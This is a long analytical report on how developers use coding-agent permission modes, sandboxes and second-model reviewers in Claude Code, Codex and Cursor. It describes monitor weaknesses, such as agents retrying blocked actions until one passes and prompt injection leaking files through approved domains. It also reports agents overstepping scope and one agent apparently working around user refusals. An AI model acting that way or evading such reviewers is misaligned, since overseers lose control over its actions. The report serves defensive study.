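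Independent session records show a similar distribution of turn lengths. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs between January and September 2026. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes.

Anthropic's approval and interruption figures include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. The study came out 152 days later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These are unusually heavy users, and they may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start.

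Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from users gradually setting up the product the way they like it. A developer who wanted approval prompts off from the first day, but only later learned how to disable them, would look in this data like someone whose trust had grown.

### The later figure for bypass mode

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. That is between the February study's 20% and 40%, but it doesn't show whether people had become more or less willing to turn off approvals.

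The August figure combines users at every level of experience. It is also based only on the mode at the start of each session, so it excludes people who switch to bypass mode partway through and includes people who switch out of it. By August, users could also choose auto mode, which removes most prompts but doesn't count as bypass mode.

A quarter of sessions can also come from fewer than a quarter of users. Suppose 10 out of 100 users each run 30 sessions a month in bypass mode, while the other 90 each run 10 in manual mode. Bypass mode accounts for 300 of the 1,200 sessions, or 25%, although only 10% of users chose it. The figure also doesn't separate sessions inside a container from sessions on a developer's own machine.

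### How selection could double the share

Suppose 100 people start using a coding agent. Twenty always auto-approve actions, and the other 80 always approve them by hand. All 20 auto-approvers keep using the product, but 50 of the others stop.

| | Always auto-approve | Always approve by hand | Share who auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Users who stay | 20 | 30 | 40% |

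If everyone who stays runs the same number of sessions, the share of sessions with auto-approval doubles, as it did in Anthropic's study, even though nobody changed their behaviour.

Anthropic hasn't published how many users leave or which modes they were using, so the real effect could be much smaller, or even larger. If people who lose files in bypass mode tend to abandon Claude Code, the remaining users will look more cautious than the people who started, and the study will understate how many moved to higher autonomy.

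Anthropic could test this by checking the first 50 sessions of the users who later reached 750. If they already auto-approved about 40% of those early sessions, selection would explain the increase. If they auto-approved about 20%, their behavior must have changed.

Some evidence suggests that developers differ a lot in how much autonomy they prefer. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they said they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% was unexplained. A one-time survey also can't show whether a person's preference lasts. If it does last, and people who prefer more autonomy are also more likely to keep using agents, selection could considerably raise the average autonomy among experienced users.

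Following the same people over time avoids much of this problem. *Habituation at the Gate* tracks 400 reviewers of agent-written code and compares the earlier and later halves of each person's 2025 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, although 28% of the reviewers approved a smaller share in the later half.

Every reviewer appears in both halves, so people leaving between them can't explain that increase. When the researchers separated the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, experience accounted for nearly all of the trend. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so people weren't becoming more lenient about all code. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study has no direct measure of its quality.

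This makes it more plausible that individual users also loosen their permission settings with experience, though code review is only indirect evidence.

### Trust, tedium and changing work

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval as growing trust. Similarly, in a survey of developers by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably several times, and 57.0% said they are more likely to grant permission when they trust the tool or vendor. One interviewee had come to trust the tools more as they matured.

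But people also turn off prompts without trusting the agent much. The interviewee who complained about clicking every ten seconds sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions, and described letting the agent run as "just cross[ing] my fingers". Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the software company Gusto towards bypassing checks entirely. That account comes from a customer story promoting auto mode, but it fits what the interviewee said.

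Some users may give an agent more autonomy so they can leave while it works. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away if Claude keeps stopping for approval. A developer might use bypass mode overnight even if they don't mind answering prompts during the day.

Tasks have been getting larger, which makes this more common. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* puts that share at 25.6% by May.

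More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. If each agent asks for approval every two minutes, a user running three gets a request every 40 seconds on average. However, Johnston and colleagues measured the work people gave to Codex and how long it ran, not which approval settings they used. The number of active users also grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year, so some of the change may come from new users with different work.

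Anthropic also found less human involvement in more complex tasks in a separate sample of tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These figures are estimates from a model that tended to report human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests the gap may exist because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

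In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the type of activity made very little difference to autonomy. That result doesn't count against this explanation, because the survey classes both a quick bug fix and a week-long one as debugging, so it can't show how users respond to longer or harder tasks.

Better models also give users a reason to intervene less. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic doubts that model improvements alone explain why the longest turns grew, because these turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each release. That argument is fairly weak, because people take time to learn what a new model can do, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would smooth out sudden changes.

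A user's 750th session also comes months after their first, often with a newer model and an improved product, so experience may not explain all of the rise in autonomy. Comparing people who were new in October with people who were new in January would show how much of the rise came from better tools, provided similar people signed up in both months.

These explanations can all be true. Growing trust is probably not the only cause, since at least one interviewee turned off prompts while openly doubting the result. Selection is the explanation to check first, because Anthropic could test it without a new study.

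### What the rise in interruptions means

Experienced users interrupt Claude more often than new users do, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. On this reading, new users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when they notice a problem. If experienced users were simply giving up on supervision, they would probably interrupt less.

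The rise in interruptions could also mean that there are more problems to notice. Anthropic says experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and its data show more interruptions as tasks get more complex.

A user interrupts to correct a mistake only if Claude makes one and the user notices it. If Claude goes wrong in 10% of turns and the user notices half of the mistakes, the user interrupts 5% of turns. The rate rises to 9% if the user starts noticing 90% of the mistakes, but also if Claude goes wrong in 18% of turns and the user still notices only half. Supervision has improved only in the first case, and telling the two apart would require a count of the mistakes users missed.

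Users' reasons for interrupting don't fully show whether they were watching for errors. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone. Interruptions of that last kind don't indicate an error, and they are weak evidence of whether the user was watching for one.

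Some interruptions may also replace refusals at approval prompts. Suppose a turn in manual mode contains five prompts, and the user independently refuses 3% of prompts, the rate Anthropic reported in August. The user would then refuse at least one action in about 14% of turns. If the user switches to bypass mode, nearly all of those refusals disappear. Their interruptions could rise from 5% to 9% of turns even though they stop Claude less often overall.

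The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. It is small in absolute terms, from one interruption to about two in a 20-turn session.

Interruptions are also only a small part of how people correct agents. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The 46% is approximate because a language model labelled the pushback. A user who waits for the agent to finish and then asks for fixes may be supervising closely without ever interrupting.

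Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September. Over much of the same period, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to more than 50%. These are averages across a changing group of users, so they don't show whether individuals interrupt more as they gain experience. Baumann and colleagues also tracked who wrote the code, not who approved the actions. A developer can let the agent write everything and still approve each edit.

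One clear sign that users were paying attention in these sessions is that they often interrupted the agent just before it began carrying out a plan. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one that presents a finished plan, although such calls make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Interrupting at that point is closer to refusing an approval prompt than to catching a mistake in progress, and users in bypass mode may not get the same opportunity.

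Even careful monitoring can catch a mistake too late because an interruption, unlike an approval prompt, comes after the agent has started acting. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but a push or a deletion may finish before they have read the command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervene because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A higher interruption rate is therefore better evidence that people are steering the work than that they could prevent serious damage.

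### Whether users become more cautious after a bad experience

If people turn approvals off because they trust the agent, some would presumably turn them back on after it does something harmful, but there is little evidence on whether they do.

One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, however, developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions more loosely. Hearing about a failure, such as a deleted database, is different from experiencing one.

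Some interviewees had unpleasant surprises themselves. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. The interviewee who had read the horror stories refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. This interviewee suspected it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues didn't follow up to see whether these people changed their settings.

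People don't all move in the same direction. In *Habituation at the Gate*, 28% of code reviewers became less approving. Some may have found serious mistakes in agents' code, but the paper doesn't connect changes in individual reviewers' behavior to particular incidents.

Usage data could also miss the strongest reactions. Someone who loses a week's work might stop using the agent and drop out of the data, or might stay in bypass mode but move the agent into a container or start making backups. A study that looked only at permission modes would record neither response as an increase in caution.

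### Data that would separate trust from tedium

Users in manual mode usually come to trust the agent more and tire of approving its actions at the same time. If a user switches to bypass mode after 100 successful tasks, it is therefore hard to tell whether trust, tedium or both led to the switch.

The difference matters for product design. If tedium drives the move, cutting out pointless prompts could keep more people in modes with some review. If trust drives it, fewer prompts won't make much difference, and it matters more whether the agent has earned that trust. Several comparisons could help:

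| Comparison | Expected result if trust matters most | Expected result if tedium matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Users with equal numbers of successful tasks but different numbers of prompts | They move to bypass mode at similar rates | Those who saw more prompts move sooner |
| Randomly chosen users who get fewer prompts, with the same agent | About as many move to bypass mode | Fewer move |
| The same users before and after a serious mistake by the agent | Many return to a stricter mode | Few return, or they soon leave it again |
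| Different kinds of task for the same user | They drop approvals where the agent has done well | They drop approvals where prompts are most frequent |

The randomised comparison would give the strongest evidence, but the vendor would need to choose carefully how to reduce prompts. A sandbox would reduce them, but it would also give users a good reason to feel safer. Combining several harmless requests into one prompt would cut interruptions without changing what the agent can access.

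To make the other comparisons, researchers would need records of when each user changed modes, how many prompts they had answered, whether recent tasks had succeeded and whether the agent was running in a container. They would also need to include people who quit. A large sample isn't enough if it has few sessions per person. A later Anthropic study analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

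A vendor could also ask users why they are switching when they switch. The answers would be useful, though users who are tired of prompts may find it easier to say they trust the agent.

Repeating the February study with today's new users wouldn't answer the question, because many of them now start in auto mode and see few prompts to get tired of.

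## Using a sandbox instead of approval prompts

A sandbox can remove most approval prompts without giving the agent full access to the user's machine. The user accepts limits in advance, usually a set of folders and websites the agent can use. The agent works within those limits without asking for approval, and the product prompts the user only when the agent needs to go outside them.

Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* reports that broad allowlist entries such as `zsh`, and even seemingly harmless ones such as `find`, gave the agent more permission than intended. Cursor therefore decided to confine commands in a sandbox instead of writing ever finer rules. This also avoids the gaps in lists of forbidden commands, because no shell command can read a file that the sandbox puts out of reach.

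### One command from start to finish

Suppose a Claude Code user in manual mode has turned on the sandbox and chosen to let sandboxed commands run without approval. The agent runs `./build.sh`, which compiles the project and copies the finished program to a `tools` folder in the user's home folder.

Claude Code first checks the command against the user's saved rules. No deny or ask rule matches, so the script runs without a prompt.

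The script and every process it starts run inside the sandbox. Compiling works because commands can write to the project folder, but the copy fails because the `tools` folder is outside the boundary and the operating system refuses the write. An approval prompt appears before a command has done anything, whereas a sandbox can stop a command halfway through. Here, the newly compiled files are already in the project when the copy fails.

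Claude reads the error and may try the command again with the sandbox turned off. Anthropic's documentation explains who approves the retry in each mode:

| Permission mode | Who approves running the command outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | The user |
| `auto` | A reviewing model |
| `dontAsk` | Nobody: Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass | Nobody: the command runs |

An allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox, so a rule saved months earlier can let this happen without a prompt.

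If the user approves the retry, the whole script runs with the user's full access, although it needed only one more folder. Adding that folder to the sandbox's writable paths would solve the problem and keep the script confined. The code editor Zed makes this choice clearer by listing in its prompt the extra privileges the agent requests and the reason for the request.

If a script contacts a site that isn't on the user's list of allowed sites, Claude Code keeps the script in the sandbox while the user decides whether to allow the site. In auto mode, the agent lists the sites a command needs before running it, and the reviewing model checks them along with the command. That approval expires when the command finishes.

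The sandbox restricts commands much less in bypass mode. Retries run outside it without a prompt, and sandboxed commands can by default contact any site the user hasn't blocked. A user who wants firm limits without prompts has to turn off the retry and lock the list of sites. Codex users can get a similar result by combining the `workspace-write` sandbox with the `never` policy.

### File and network limits

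Default limits differ most in how they treat the network. The table combines the documentation from Anthropic with OpenAI's for Codex and Cursor's for its Auto-review mode:

| Product | Sandbox on by default | Commands can write to | Commands can read | Network access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | The project, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | Nearly the whole computer | None; asks about each new site |
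| Codex | Yes | The project and folders the user adds | Files the user hasn't blocked | None |
| Cursor | Yes | The project and temporary folders | The whole computer, unless the user limits reading to the project | A built-in list of developer sites |

These defaults leave most files readable, including many that hold passwords and keys, so the network limit has to prevent a command from sending them elsewhere. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both network and file limits, because a compromised agent could leak the keys it can read if it had no network limits, and could change parts of the system to gain network access if it had no file limits.

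In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each site's name against the user's lists. Cursor also blocks private network addresses by default, according to its *sandbox.json reference*, so a command can't contact a database on the office network until the user permits it.

On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all sandbox commands with Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system and is also used by Chrome's sandbox. The product generates a profile of what a command may do, and macOS applies that profile to the command and every process it starts.

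On Linux, products combine several features to build a sandbox. Landlock restricts which files a process can use. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, such as a request to open a network connection. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes Codex using Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network. By May 2026, Codex had added bubblewrap, a tool that gives a command its own view of the computer's files, processes and network, according to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026). Claude Code relies mainly on bubblewrap, while Cursor uses it only when Landlock isn't available.

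Windows support is less consistent. Codex has a native sandbox built on Windows access controls. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on Windows unless the user installs it inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows.

### A boundary around commands or around the whole agent

A command sandbox restricts the programs the agent starts, but the agent itself runs outside it. A container or virtual machine can hold the agent, its file tools and its connections to other services. A container shares the host machine's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own, as the University of Cambridge explains in its guide to Docker's sandboxes. A flaw in a shared kernel can therefore expose the host.

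| Boundary | What it contains | Kernel | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start | Shared | Some tools fail, and others aren't covered |
| Sandbox around the agent's process | The agent, its tools and its commands | Shared | The user must list folders and sites before starting |
| Container | The same, with a separate set of files | Shared | Someone must build and maintain it |
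| Virtual machine | The same, with a separate operating system | Its own | It uses more resources and is harder to monitor |

Anthropic says the command sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work. It calls for a larger boundary in bypass mode, but in auto mode that boundary is optional extra protection.

Claude Cowork shows the trade-off between strict isolation and reliability. The first version ran the entire agent in a virtual machine that had access only to the folders the user had shared. Anthropic says that no program outside the machine could make exceptions. In Claude Code, by contrast, a program outside the sandbox controls whether each command is confined, so a tired user can approve an exception with one click.

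But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't respond at all. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine, where the agent can help the user fix the problem, and kept code execution inside. It also moved locally installed connections to other services outside, partly because some needed to interact with programs on the user's computer.

The virtual machine also created a problem for company security teams, whose monitoring software could detect that it was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

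### How many prompts a sandbox removes

Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) that sandboxing cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84% among its own staff. Anthropic repeated the figure in May 2026 without mentioning that it came from internal use, which makes it easy to mistake for a result from customers.

Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (February 2026) reported a smaller figure, with sandboxed agents stopping 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

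Anthropic's reduction would leave 16 of every 100 interruptions and Cursor's would leave 60, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's sandbox works better. Claude Code's manual mode asks about most commands, so there were many prompts to remove, while Cursor's users could already avoid some through allowlists. The companies' users may also have given their agents different work.

Fewer prompts could help people pay attention, since Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on, so cutting prompts wouldn't by itself stop people from approving them.

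A sandbox mainly removes prompts for commands it can confine, such as running tests. It leaves requests for access outside the sandbox, so the remaining prompts matter more on average than prompts did before. A user who approves one of these requests without reading it may remove the protection that made it safe to skip the other prompts.

### What a sandbox leaves exposed

Claude Code's own file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so blocking sandboxed commands from reading a password file doesn't stop the tool from reading it. A permission rule that denies reading the file blocks both the commands and the tool. Locally installed connections to other services also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop and needs approval for each application.

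Approving a website can permit more than the user expects. Claude Cowork could not work without allowing traffic to Anthropic's own servers. A security report showed that hidden instructions in a file could cause Claude to upload the user's other files to someone else's Anthropic account. The upload went to an approved address, so the network filter let it through. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials. It now advises treating approval of a site as permission to use everything the site can do.

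Broad entries in a sandbox's list of allowed sites are risky. Cursor's default list includes `github.com`, where people can publish files as well as download them. Claude Code's proxy checks a site's name but doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a harmless download from an upload of private code. Anthropic warns that allowing `github.com` can let data leak.

A sandboxed agent can still do a great deal of damage inside the project folder. It can delete uncommitted work or add a serious bug to code that someone later runs elsewhere. Claude Cowork can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. An agent that can edit but not delete can still replace a document's contents with something useless, so users still need backups or a file system that can undo changes.

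The sandbox can reduce supervision inside the project. If sandboxed commands run automatically, the agent can change a file with a shell command, without the approval prompt that its editing tool would trigger in manual mode.

### Setup problems and real credentials

The sandbox needs no extra software on a Mac. On Linux it needs two packages, and the default security policy in recent versions of Ubuntu blocks one of them until the user changes the policy. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Organisations that require a sandbox can configure Claude Code not to start in that case.

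NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agents' sandboxes fail in containers without any warning to the user. A silent failure is more dangerous than having no sandbox if the user has turned off approval prompts because they believe the sandbox is active. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox by asking Claude to run a few commands that should fail. Commands that the user types directly into Claude Code normally run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it.

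Some common tools don't work inside the sandbox even when it is set up correctly. Docker, which many developers use to run containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Most database programs ignore the proxy, so they can't connect even to a server the user has approved. On macOS, git can't push code over SSH, a common way to sign in to a code server. The user can switch to another sign-in method or let git's network commands run outside the sandbox, where they can contact any site.

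Work with real accounts is harder to sandbox. An agent that deploys a website needs credentials for the hosting service. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so its commands can read credential files by default. If the user blocks access, deployment fails. NVIDIA adds that developers often keep such secrets in the project folder, which the agent needs for its work.

Claude Code can instead give a command a placeholder for the real credential. When the command contacts an approved site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value, so the command can sign in without holding the credential. To do this, the proxy must decrypt the traffic, using a feature Anthropic labels experimental. On macOS, this substitution works for credentials stored as environment variables (named values that programs read when they start), but not for credential files, which Claude Code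 blocks entirely.

Hiding a credential makes it harder to steal but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the credential allows its holder to delete a live database, the agent can still send the delete request without seeing the password. A credential with fewer permissions offers better protection. Anthropic notes that companies can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

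### How friction leads to full access

Each time the sandbox blocks an action, the user has a reason to loosen its limits. Codex users can easily stop these interruptions by choosing full access from the menu, but this removes both the file and network limits, even if only the network limit was causing trouble. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that, before OpenAI added a reviewing model, users had to choose between frequent approvals and a full-access mode that "removes friction at the expense of oversight".

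Cursor's network settings have created a similar incentive. In a forum thread titled *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user reported approval prompts for network requests even with the built-in list of allowed sites turned on. A reply confirmed the problem. The agent doesn't have the list and requests general network permission, which Cursor treats as exceeding the user's settings. Choosing "Allow All" stops the prompts but gives sandboxed commands access to the whole internet.

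Wang and colleagues describe the wider dilemma for vendors, which is that open defaults get in users' way less than closed ones but lead to more incidents. Neither OpenAI nor Cursor appears to have published how many users choose full access because of failures at the sandbox boundary. Some users probably choose it for other reasons, such as already working inside a container.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes managed settings that permit only the two sandboxed modes, so OpenAI's own staff can't remove the sandbox to avoid interruptions. Instead, OpenAI reduces interruptions by approving familiar websites in advance and letting selected commands run outside the sandbox, such as those that display proposed code changes on GitHub. Its example settings also let the agent write anywhere in the user's `~/development` folder. This avoids prompts when a task involves several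 projects, but a mistake in one project can then damage the others.

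## Using a second model to approve actions

A sandbox can stop a command from damaging another project, but it doesn't check whether the user wanted the agent to delete a folder in the current project. Vendors use a second model to judge this by comparing the action with the user's request.

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor send different actions to their reviewing models and give them different information. Those choices largely determine which mistakes the models can catch.

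### The two stages of auto mode

Most tool calls in Claude Code's auto mode skip the reviewing model because they match a saved rule, read files or edit the project. The model reviews the rest, which are mainly shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and requests to start a subagent, a helper agent that takes on part of the task. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends every allow rule for shell commands while auto mode is on. This sends nearly all shell commands to the model, which slows the agent somewhat.

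In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, the model reviews each remaining action in up to two stages:

1. It answers only "yes" or "no" to blocking the action, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
2. If the answer is "yes", the model gets the same material again and reasons through the case before making a final decision.

Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that look suspicious. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

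| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 of the 850 mistaken blocks that the first stage would make in 10,000 calls. But it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepted these misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

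The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test omits overeager actions that nobody noticed.

Even if a model rarely blocks harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are overeager. At Anthropic's rates, auto mode would block about eight of them and let two run, but it would also block about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

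### Why the agent's explanations are withheld

Claude Code gives the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic excludes the agent's messages because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It excludes tool results because a file or web page could contain a prompt injection aimed at the reviewing model.

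Anthropic tried giving the model other combinations of inputs. When the model also received the agent's messages and tool results, it did worse on the overeager cases. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding tool results from the second model also hides useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the second model can't see the list of jobs the agent read, so it can't confirm whose job that is. It can review a script the agent has just written, because the script's text appears in an earlier tool call, but it normally can't read a script that was already in the project.

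Claude Code now fills some of these gaps itself. According to Anthropic, the approving model also receives `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions that the agent reads. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and gives the approving model the result.

A separate check scans tool results for prompt injections before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. An attacker therefore has to get past that scan, mislead the agent, and have the agent propose an action that the reviewing model approves.

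### What counts as the user's permission

Auto mode has two kinds of blocking rules. Hard rules, such as the built-in one against sending sensitive data to an outside destination, apply even when the user asks for the action. To send the data anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Soft rules block actions such as a force push unless the user specifically asks for them.

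A user's request can clear a block only if it describes the action closely. "Force-push this branch" can clear it, but "clean up the repo" can't because it doesn't mention a force push, and "you can force-push" can't because it doesn't say which branch. Permission normally covers one action, so the agent needs new permission for the next force push.

Anthropic examined the model's misses in March and found that most were mistakes in judging permission. The model usually recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the model treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

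### What happens after a block

When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Users can't change either limit. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

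Unattended runs have no user to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. By November, it instead refused the action and let the agent keep working, which gives the agent more chances to find a version the approving model allows. If that model missed 17% of attempts and its mistakes were independent, an agent trying five variations would get at least one through about 61% of the time. The model's mistakes are probably related, so the true figure would be lower, but the limit matters most when an agent keeps trying.

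### Codex reviews only requests to leave the sandbox

Codex's Auto-review sends far fewer actions to a model, because most actions stay inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, using proportions from OpenAI's internal use in spring 2026:

| What happens | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action stays inside the sandbox and runs | 9,280 |
| The agent asks to go outside the sandbox, and the model approves | 713 |
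| The model refuses, and the agent continues in a safer way | 4 |
| The model refuses, and the agent stops to ask the user | 3 |

The user would have answered 720 prompts with manual approval, but the agent interrupts them three times with Auto-review. This fits OpenAI's estimate that sessions stop for approval about 200 times less often. The model refuses about 1% of the requests it reviews, or 0.07% of all actions. These proportions depend on the work and on how restrictive the user has made the sandbox.

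The illustration doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To measure such mistakes, OpenAI used test cases, many of them synthetic, because its staff's sessions contained too few dangerous actions. The model caught 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI also counted prompt injections that deleted or altered data, the second figure fell to 90.2%, though its researchers often agreed that the cases the model allowed weren't serious.

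On a third test, the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench, the score was 96.1%. This measure is lenient because OpenAI counted a session as caught if the model would have refused any one of its actions, even though an earlier action might already have done the damage.

OpenAI's model missed 9.7% of overeager actions in cases OpenAI generated, and Anthropic's missed 17% in cases taken from real sessions. One set of cases may be harder than the other, so these rates don't show which model is more accurate.

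The two companies also show the reviewing model different information. According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing information with read-only checks, though it rarely does. This access could help the reviewer work out whose job the agent is about to cancel, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's arguments and to planted text. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

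Codex ends the agent's current turn after the reviewing model refuses three actions in a row, or 10 of the last 50 it reviewed. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the model reviews the retry too and can refuse it again.

### Cursor's three-step check

Cursor checks the allowlist first, then the sandbox, and sends the remaining calls to its reviewing model. The model can open files before it decides, so it can read `script.py` instead of judging only the command `python script.py`.

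Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor chose a small model because every reviewed action has to wait for its answer. A small model may be somewhat less accurate, since OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and what the user intended.

Cursor tested its model on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions, along with synthetic dangerous cases. It ran the same cases repeatedly because inconsistent decisions, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, probably mean the model's instructions are unclear. In use, the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the model misses. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* recommends the allowlist and manual approval for people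 who need strict control.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Most actions except reads and project edits | Mainly requests to leave the sandbox | Calls that aren't on the allowlist and can't run in the sandbox |
| Agent's messages | Withheld | Visible updates included | Not specified |
| Information beyond the user's request and the action | Project instructions and some facts about git | Tool results and read-only checks | Custom instructions and project files |
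| After repeated blocks | Prompts the user | Ends the turn | No published limit; the agent can ask for approval after any block |

### Tests that Anthropic arranged

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot project with Anthropic. Apollo, a British AI safety company, inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, ran existing benchmarks and conducted dynamic attack exercises. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others for a second test.

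Anthropic improved auto mode mainly by giving the model more context, such as whether a code repository is public. It also published miss rates, which Apollo's article doesn't include. On the attacks Apollo had kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic hadn't seen these attacks, so the improvement suggests that the changes also work beyond the examples it had seen. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

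Apollo also asked when the second model should step in, which can't be determined from its miss rate. If an agent adds a risky line to a deployment script, the line does nothing until someone runs the script. Blocking the edit may interrupt harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent damage.

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare products' resistance to prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it did not share with Anthropic and ran each one 10 times.

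| Agent's model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |

The result for auto mode is mostly evidence about the agents' own models, which resisted almost every attack even in bypass mode and so left the reviewing model very little to catch. Codex with full access was more vulnerable, and switching it to Auto-review reduced the attackers' success rate by about 69%. But that switch also restores the sandbox, so the test can't show how much of the reduction came from the reviewing model.

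The 0% also doesn't rule out successful attacks of other kinds. Ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent tests. If each scenario counts once, zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, without the protections in either company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

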